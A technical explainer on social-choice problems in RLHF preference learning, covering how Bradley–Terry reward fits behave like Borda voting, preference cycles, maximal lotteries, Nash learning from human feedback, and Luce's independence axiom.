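$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - p(y,z)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero, and so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,p(y,z) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's Borda score, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. The right side is the average win rate the model predicts. So the fit gets every answer's average win rate right even when it is wrong about every pair. In the example, the model predicts that A wins 44% of its comparisons with B and 76% of those with C, which average to the correct 60%.

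Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$. This function increases with $t$ and is the same for every answer. The Borda score of an answer $y$ equals $f(r(y))$, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

The proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum and that all the answers are compared against the same mix of other answers. If the mix varies, $f$ differs from answer to answer, and an answer that wins half its comparisons against strong answers can get a higher reward than one that wins 60% against weak ones.

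Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between actual and predicted averages to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true, so they treated the equation as a fact about the correct strengths. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009 and stated the result about rankings in nearly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF, where the votes may depend on hidden context such as who the rater is. The paper adds a small penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a finite minimum.

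The theorem also covers DPO, at least when the policy can represent any distribution. Training then multiplies an answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that increases with the answer's Borda score. IPO would also favor B, though by a different amount.

### Is B the wrong answer?

One argument for B is that every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority. They also report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Which answer would do people more good depends on how strongly they feel, which their rankings don't measure.

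The influence of C is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward. Only 5% of raters like C best, and adding it changes nobody's preference between A and B. But B beats C by a wider margin than A does, and including those comparisons gives B the higher reward. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Luce's condition still holds inside the fitted model because the Bradley–Terry formula guarantees it.

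Policy training can turn this small change in reward into a large change in behavior. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, the trained policy writes B about nine times as often as A. If the raters had never seen C, the trained policy would write A about 58 times as often as B.

The effect can occur without carefully tuned percentages. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward fitted to these votes favors red although most of the group likes blue best.

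### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, according to Halpern and colleagues. This may reduce noise, but it also changes the voting rule. The Borda proof still applies, with a 1 or a 0 in place of each vote share, so an answer's reward depends on how many other answers it beats by majority. This is the *Copeland rule*. In our example A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. Adding another answer could displace A only if a majority preferred the new answer to A.

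*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this procedure when several raters judge each pair. The paper proves that, with unconstrained scores and a full ranking from every rater, the procedure always puts a Condorcet winner first and never reverses a unanimous preference.

The new labels don't show how large each majority was. A 60% preference for A over B and a 95% preference for B over C are recorded the same way. In the example, the new labels also never favor a lower-ranked response over a higher-ranked one, so the best-fitting reward gaps are infinite, as with unanimous votes in DPO. If nothing limits the gaps, the policy will stop writing B, although 40% of raters prefer it to A.

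### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each answer has its own free score, ordinary Bradley–Terry training satisfies unanimity, meaning that it scores $y$ above $z$ if every rater prefers $y$ to $z$. This is because anyone who prefers $z$ to a third answer also prefers $y$ to that answer, so $y$ has the higher Borda score.

But reward models compute scores from features, which can break the guarantee. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and assume that each rater's preferences also follow such a sum. They prove that the fitted reward can still rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. The result holds for a wide class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, so changing the link function to Thurstone's normal curve doesn't prevent this.

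A small invented example shows how this happens. A reward model scores poems by a weighted sum of tidiness and humor. Three quarters of raters value the two equally, and the rest dislike tidiness and don't care about humor. They compare three kinds of pair:

| The first poem, relative to the second | Raters who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| 1 point tidier | 75% |
| 1 point tidier and 1 point funnier | 75% |
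| 0.2 points less tidy and 0.3 points funnier | 100% |

In the first two rows, an extra point of humor makes no difference to the vote. Fitted to those rows alone, the model gives tidiness a weight of 1.10 and humor a weight of zero, so it gets the third row wrong. What happens when we add votes on the third kind of pair depends on how many there are. Suppose there are 100 votes on each of the first two kinds:

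| Votes on the third kind | Weight on tidiness | Weight on humor | Predicted preference for the unanimous favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.65 | 61% |

With 20 votes, all for the same kind of poem, the model still predicts a slight preference for the other kind. Its two weights can't match all three vote shares, so the fit depends mostly on the more numerous comparisons.

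Even when raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted reward can contradict their unanimous preference between two answers. In Ge and colleagues' proof, which uses six answers, these two have nearly identical features, so the comparison between them has very little influence on the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree, large weights raise the loss because they make the dissenting votes very improbable. This limits how large the fitted weights can be, and the fit sets them mainly to match common comparisons and pairs whose features differ a lot. A direct cap on the size of the weights can cause the same failure even with one perfectly consistent rater.

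A more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the proof to polynomials of any fixed degree and to networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. But their counterexamples need more answers as the function becomes more flexible, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for one of degree 10. A large enough network can give each answer in a fixed set its own score, which restores unanimity on that set but not for answers that the policy writes later. Both papers are theoretical, so it is unclear how often large reward models make this mistake.

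Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of people seldom agree unanimously. They are more concerned with methods that judge answers against a few written principles and treat each principle as a voter. In those methods, the failure would mean that an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

Taking a majority vote first doesn't solve this problem when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues show that it restores a different guarantee: if a majority ranking of all the answers exists and the features can express it, the fit returns that ranking. But they also prove that every rule that fits such a reward using only the majorities can reverse a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one, so when the features can't satisfy every majority, it may violate the unanimous one.

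Their own method builds the ranking from the top. For first place, it considers only the answers that some weighted sum could rank first without reversing any unanimous preference, and it chooses the one with the most majority wins. It fills each lower place the same way. The method respects unanimity, and an answer that most raters rank first always comes first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programs instead of a loss. One version always ranks a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimity. When majorities are circular, it drops some majority preferences, but never a unanimous one.

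Both methods are designed to get the order right, but an order alone does not specify the size of the reward gaps. Ge and colleagues' method accepts any weights that produce the chosen ranking. This is a serious limitation for policy training, where the gaps determine how far the policy moves.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the data rather than the loss. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of feature space. Real comparisons are unlikely to meet these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could select or reweight pairs to come closer to them. A linear reward fitted to such data can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

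### One vote per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though it can overrule majorities, because developers usually pay for only one vote on each pair. If exactly one rater judges every pair of answers to a prompt, each observed vote share is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules coincide. Xiao and colleagues prove that in this case an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and that if the votes form a consistent ranking, the rewards give the same ranking.

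The proof is correct, but the "majority" in it is a single person, so the theorem guarantees only that the rewards agree with the votes in the dataset, which may differ from what most people would prefer. In our example, suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.4 \times 0.95 = 38\%$. So even under the theorem's assumption, B is slightly more likely than A to come first. If one rater judges all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time, because the fit reproduces that rater's ranking.

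When a network is shared across prompts and many of them have similar answers, it can't fit each vote separately, and its predictions move towards the average across raters. The effective vote shares are then no longer 0 or 1, so the theorem's assumption doesn't describe the fit well.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of votes, and warn that it could disappear if developers collect several votes per pair and fit them in the ordinary way. Their assumption also doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward respects unanimous votes. If the three recorded votes are A over B, B over C and C over A, all three answers get the same reward, although every recorded vote between A and B favors A.

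### Testing whether the model fits

To test whether a given link function suits a dataset, Makur and Singh split the votes on each pair in half and fit scores to the first half. They use the second half to estimate the squared difference between each pair's real win rate and the fitted model's prediction, then sum these estimates over all pairs. They simulate many datasets in which the model is true, and treat the total as suspicious if it exceeds 95% of the simulated totals.

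Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, with up to 200 votes per pair of chatbots. They started with the five chatbots that appeared most often and worked up to 21, repeating the test on different random splits of the votes. For small groups, only about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, so both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models fitted well. With 21 chatbots, about 60% exceeded it. They suggest rating chatbots in groups of about nine.

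Some increase with group size would appear even if the model's typical error per pair stayed the same, because a test on more chatbots uses more votes and can detect smaller errors. The test also treats "X shown first, Y second" and "Y shown first, X second" as separate matchups. If voters tend to favor the answer they see first, that counts as misfit even when every chatbot has a single underlying strength.

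Makur and Singh found a similar pattern in basketball. Both models were consistent with the results of 12 NBA teams over a few recent seasons, but the test increasingly rejected them as earlier seasons were added. They conclude that one score per team can't describe a long period. This is plausible because teams change players, but the longer periods also included more games, which made the test more sensitive.

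These tests are possible because the same pairs of chatbots or basketball teams meet many times. In the A, B, C example, where the fit is wrong by 16 points on every pair, a standard likelihood-ratio test would need about 20 votes per pair to detect the problem four times out of five. That is few for a chatbot leaderboard, but far more than most pairs of answers in a reward-model dataset receive.

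## The assumption of a single utility, and preferences that run in cycles

The raters in the A, B, C example disagreed, but their majorities still ranked A over B and C, and B over C. Bradley–Terry training got this order wrong, although scores that give the right order exist. If the majorities run in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

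A cycle can come from one rater who weighs the answers' qualities differently from pair to pair. That person has no single utility for a reward model to learn. A cycle can also come from a group of raters who each have a consistent ranking, and it then appears only when we add up their votes.

### One person who weighs several qualities

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles in one person's choices, and published it in 1969 as *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles:

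| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize (dollars) | Average winnings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

Tversky showed each chance as the shaded part of a disk, without numbers, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Someone who ignores such a small difference chooses the larger prize, and so prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so the same person may choose e over a. Tversky picked eight students after a preliminary session and had them choose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. Most showed the cycle he had predicted. A rater's preferences could form a similar cycle over a series of answers, each slightly less accurate and slightly better written than the one before.

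People's choices vary, so a few inconsistent choices don't prove a cycle. Tversky tested a condition called *weak stochastic transitivity*: if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must also pick A over C at least half the time. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analyzed his data in 1985 with a corrected test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies. They found that much of the data was compatible with people having a consistent ranking at any moment but changing it from one occasion to the next.

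This explanation can be wrong, because it limits how strong a cycle can be. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If every choice comes from some ranking, and the mix of rankings is the same for every pair, then

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

A person who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each violates weak stochastic transitivity. A ranking that changes from one choice to the next can still explain this cycle, because the three probabilities sum to 1.8 and changing rankings allow a sum of up to 2. At 75% each, the sum would be 2.25, so changing rankings couldn't explain the cycle.

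The re-analyses don't prove that people are transitive, either. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to reject transitivity may only mean that there is too little data. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails until the votes show otherwise. If the preferred answer gets exactly 60% of the votes in each of three pairs, the test requires about 105 votes per pair before we can conclude, at the 5% level, that the preferences are transitive. Reward-model data usually has only one or a few votes per pair.

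### Consistent people whose majorities form a cycle

Take three groups of equal size:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each a two-thirds majority. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

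The three answers are in exactly the same position, so if raters compare all the pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. A model that knew the true percentages would have an expected loss of

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.637$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. The difference is small, and it can't be larger in a cycle of three equal majorities among consistent people, because the inequality above caps each majority at two thirds. But a developer would also see a loss of 0.693 if the raters were guessing, whereas here we can predict two votes out of three.

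With equal scores, policy training would leave the reference policy unchanged. But the votes are a finite sample, so one answer gets a slightly higher score by luck, and if the KL penalty is weak, training can move the policy far toward that answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* simulated 2,048 votes from three such groups, who ranked the colors red, green and blue. The paper trained a reward model on the votes and used it to train a language model with two billion parameters, which then answered "green" every time.

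Three answers can be ranked in six ways. If we draw the share of people who hold each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produce a cycle in the group's majority preferences, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). The same paper shows that if we instead draw each person's ranking at random, some cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real opinions are more alike than random rankings. A cycle among mediocre answers is also fairly harmless if a better answer beats all of them.

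### How often cycles occur

A rater who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. For larger sets, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a *coefficient of consistency*, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models. Let $s_i$ be the number of wins of answer $i$ among $n$ answers. Three answers fail to form a cycle exactly when one of them beats the other two, so the number of cycles of three is

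$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The coefficient is $1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of cycles and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. Nine answers form 84 triples, of which at most 30 can be cycles. Someone who chooses at random produces 21 cycles on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.30.

A bad rater can still produce few cycles. Someone who always picks the longer answer, for example, produces none. When Pokharel and colleagues had three language models prioritize homeless households and emergency-room patients, a Llama model was the most consistent within a run, but a Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs.

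The best recent measurement with people comes from a graphic design study, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which two panels of five professional designers compared four AI-generated images per prompt, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. The panels' majority votes contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce cycles on 21%. Zhu and colleagues also drew groups of five people and four items from older datasets, and found cycles in 11% of the draws for sushi, 15% for films and 6% for photo-style images. Individual designers produced no cycles, but this is weak evidence about individuals because each designer kept comparing until the ranking had settled.

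A panel can split into factions with incompatible tastes and still produce no cycles. If three designers rank the images one way and the other two rank them in exactly the opposite order, the majority always agrees with the three, so there is never a cycle. The low cycle rates therefore don't justify Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the designers share one weak common ordering and that such factions are ruled out. Some of the cycles they found may also be due to chance, because they asked only five people.

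For chatbots, *Inclusion Arena* (2025) reports that votes from the public website Chatbot Arena look more cyclic than votes collected inside ordinary apps on its own platform, but it doesn't report how often cycles occur in either.

Three more papers report measurements with language models as raters. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models on answers to general instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used long answers to factual questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used answers from two public preference datasets.

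| Rater | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Jahan and colleagues seem to count only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, and choosing at random would turn half of those into cycles.

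GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were close to random. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of them on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo depended less on the order, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Its cycles were most common when all three answers came from models of similar strength, where choosing the wrong answer also matters least. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of order but produced more cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 ranked models.

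More capable models produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models. The correlation weakened to −0.60 without the six models whose choices depended most on the order of the options.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models for strong stochastic transitivity by asking them to compare the same pairs many times, in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for a single utility with independent, identically distributed noise to explain, even with the order and wording fixed. In a set of dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

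A mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues take this as a sign that a language model contains several coherent sets of preferences. This is reasonable, but the same method needed the equivalent of 4.9 sets of scores to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities, and only 2.4 for its moral choices. City populations have one correct order, so the extra sets can't all represent values. Choices can also violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single utility if the noise is unequal, as in Thurstone's general law.

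### Reward or regret

Even a rater with consistent preferences may be judging something other than what the developer assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the utility of a clip of robot behavior was the sum of its rewards. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people judge by *regret* instead, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best the robot could have done from the same starting point.

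Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and loses one point per step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts an even split. Regret also takes into account the points the robot must still lose to reach the goal. After the first clip it is three steps away, for a total of −5, which is the best possible, so the regret is 0. After the second it is seven steps away, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. A model based on regret, with a logistic curve, therefore predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

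Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a simple delivery game. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to behavior that better matched their preferences.

The two models agree when raters compare complete answers to the same prompt, because the best possible answer is the same for both answers and cancels out of the comparison. The models differ when raters compare unfinished work, such as the first few steps of a long task. If raters judge unfinished work by regret, a score fitted to their votes already accounts for future steps, so a developer who adds it up over all the steps will optimize the wrong quantity.

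### Scoring answers with vectors

To represent cycles, a network can read both answers together and output the probability that the first one wins. But comparing nine answers this way takes 36 runs of the network instead of nine, and the result may depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a *general preference model*, which reads each answer once and gives it a short list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version answer $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and

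$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(a_i b_j - b_i a_j\big)$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add to one. If every $b$ is 1, the score is $a_i - a_j$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The three-group cycle now fits exactly if A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 0.89, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. The score for one point over another is the radius squared times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. From A to B this is $0.80 \times 0.866 = 0.693$, or $\log 2$, so A is preferred to B with probability two thirds. B is preferred to C, and C to A, with the same probability.

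Two numbers per answer aren't enough when a fourth answer, D, beats all three answers in a cycle. Under the formula, D beats only points less than half a turn ahead of it, but three points in a cycle surround the center, so they can't all fit within half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built datasets of this kind from UltraFeedback's ratings, and the two-number model failed to learn the cycle. With longer vectors, the model adds up several such scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an even number of answers, vectors with as many numbers as there are answers can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

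Zhang and colleagues' model was almost perfectly accurate on data they constructed to contain cycles, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than chance. Their model also consistently beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Cycles can't explain the RewardBench result, because each prompt comes with one preferred and one rejected answer. The gain may come from another part of the design, which lets the prompt determine how much each pair of numbers counts.

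A table of pairwise preferences doesn't determine which answer the policy should give. If we reward each answer for its average win rate against a fixed set of alternatives, as IPO does, each answer again gets a single number, its Borda score.

### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends an old voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. The rule chooses a lottery, meaning a probability for each answer, that no other lottery can beat. In symbols, $\pi$ is a *maximal lottery* if

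$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y') \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

For three equal groups, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. If the groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the voters, A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%.

| Answer | Average win rate | Probability in the maximal lottery |
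|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% | 50% |
| B | **55%** | 20% |
| C | 42.5% | 30% |

If raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives B the highest reward. With a weak penalty, the policy would write B nearly every time, although 65% of people prefer A to B. The maximal lottery writes B least often, and when its answers are compared with any single fixed answer, people prefer the lottery's half the time. C has the lowest average win rate but appears more often than B because it beats A, the lottery's most frequent answer.

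If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the earlier example with groups of 60%, 35% and 5%, it therefore picks A, while Bradley–Terry training picks B. But it also picks the goldfish poem with tidy couplets every time, although a quarter of raters prefer the other poem. The lottery randomizes when majority preferences form a cycle, and otherwise minority preferences have no effect on its choice.

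*Jackpot!* compared standard RLHF with a training method that approximates the maximal lottery. With the three equal groups, for which RLHF always answered "green", the new method gave each color about a third of the time. With the five people, three of whom like blue best, the new method nearly always answered "blue", whether or not green was an option. RLHF favored "blue" when red was the only alternative, but switched to "red" when green was added. These are toy problems with one prompt and one-word answers. Linear programming can find the maximal lottery for a short list of answers, but a language model has too many possible answers to list.

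### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, approach the same target by training. They treat the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that people prefer, and look for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing policy. Without a KL penalty it is the maximal lottery. In practice, Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty for each player. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes the first version of this approach to Wang and colleagues, earlier the same year.

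Training a policy to beat its previous version doesn't work in a cycle. If the policy writes A, the best reply is C, then B, then A again, and it never settles. Averaging all the past policies would help, but a developer would have to store many copies of a large network. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\,e^{\eta\,P(y \,\succ\, \pi_{\text{mix}})}$$

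Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The mixture pulls the opponent back towards the reference policy, which damps the cycling. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game if the policy can represent any distribution over answers. For a real language model, the policy and the mixture each write an answer, a preference model compares them, and the policy's reward is the probability that its answer wins.

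This method requires two generated answers for each comparison and a preference model that takes both as input. With enough data, the preference model can fit every pair separately, so the result, unlike a misspecified Bradley–Terry reward, shouldn't depend on how often raters compared each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, the method also has optimal welfare guarantees.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also more stable. In one of their examples, the preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle. If the first group is 32.3% of the population and the others are 33.8% each, a policy that maximizes only the Bradley–Terry reward always produces the first answer. If the first group is instead slightly larger than the others, the policy always produces the second. The equilibrium keeps the probability of each answer close to a third in both cases. But this stability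 depends on the cycle. With only two answers and an almost even vote, the equilibrium without a penalty also switches from one answer to the other when the majority changes.

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, the policy that wins most often can differ from the one with the highest average reward. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 0. Another writes answers that score −1 four times out of five and 6 the rest of the time. The second has the higher average reward, 0.4, but people prefer the first policy's answer 59% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether the answers that score 6 are really that much more valuable, or whether people just prefer them very consistently.

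For their main experiment, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries with those of an RLHF baseline. They describe the results as promising.

Later methods simplify the game by having the policy play against itself. Gokul Swamy and colleagues published one such method in 2024, and *Jackpot!* tested it. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its share of wins against the others. If the policy writes A too often, C wins more of its comparisons and becomes more common. Once every answer the policy writes wins half the time, they all earn the same reward, so training no longer favors one over another.

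Yue Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used a related method on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 17% to 28.5%. That is a large gain, but AlpacaEval compares every model with the same fixed opponent, so it can't show whether a policy has become harder for other policies to beat, which is the goal of the Nash objective.

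## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicate answers

Raters can violate the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions even if their preferences contain no cycles. For example, adding a near-copy of a goldfish poem to the options can lead raters who like the poem to split their choices between the two versions. This changes the original's odds against a rival, which Luce's rule doesn't allow.

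### Two conditions with one name

Luce's condition requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. It concerns choice probabilities and can hold or fail for a single person. Arrow's condition concerns rules that combine many people's rankings, and requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Bradley–Terry training assumes Luce's condition but can violate Arrow's when raters disagree, as in the earlier example, where answer C caused B to rank ahead of A.

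Papers on reward modeling use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for both Luce's condition and Arrow's. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) means Luce's, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* means Arrow's. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the condition as the assumption that all users share one utility function, which is more than Luce's condition requires. In a counterexample from Xu and colleagues, each recipe has a basic appeal, to which each person adds a personal amount drawn independently for every recipe from a Gumbel distribution. People then prefer different recipes, but their choices as a group follow Luce's rule exactly. The rule fails when the personal amounts are correlated across recipes, so that someone who likes one recipe more than most people do tends to like a similar one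 more too.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to how Luce's axiom treats near-duplicate options. In the usual version of the objection, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route and fare. Luce's condition keeps the odds of car against red bus even, and commuters don't care about the color, so each option must get a third, and the share of drivers falls from a half to a third. It seems far more likely that half still drive and a quarter take each bus.

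Luce's rule goes wrong here because it gives each bus its own independent Gumbel draw, and two draws are more likely than one to beat the car. The highest of $n$ independent Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus $\log n$, so $n$ copies of an answer are together chosen as often as one answer with a score $\log n$ higher. Three copies gain 1.10, which equals the score gap between the two goldfish poems.

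Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common in generated text. A policy tends to put most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, so several samples for one prompt often differ only in wording, order or length. The number of versions that reach the raters depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

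### Why pairwise votes can't reveal the problem

To check Luce's condition for answers A and B, we need the odds between them on at least two menus. Pairwise data has only one menu containing both, so we couldn't use it earlier to distinguish ordinary from flipped Gumbel noise.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar result for *correlated probit* models, where utilities are jointly normal and may be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation give the same pairwise probabilities. In the bus example, if the car and the two buses are equally attractive on average, every pair splits 50–50 whether people's feelings about the two buses are unrelated or nearly identical. When all three options are available, however, each gets a third of the choices if those feelings are unrelated, while the car gets about half if they are nearly identical.

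Choices from three options at a time are enough to determine the correlations in this model. They can also reveal a particular violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives with fairly few votes. If 75% of people prefer poem A to poem B, and a near-copy of A would take half of A's votes, adding the copy cuts the odds of A over B from 3 to 1.5. About 200 votes with the copy and 200 without it would be enough to detect this change four times out of five. However, a typical set of options in reward-model data gets only one vote.

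Ruling out every possible violation is much harder. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove a lower bound on the number of choices that any reliable test needs. If the test covers every menu that we can form from $n$ options, the bound grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,2^n}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}$$

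where $\delta$ is the size of the smallest violation we want to detect. Going from 20 options to 40 multiplies this by about 860. If the test covers only pairs, the bound is proportional to $n/\delta^2$ and merely doubles. But a test on pairs only checks whether the pairs fit a single set of scores. A violation may occur on just one large menu, and if the data leaves that menu out, no test can find it.

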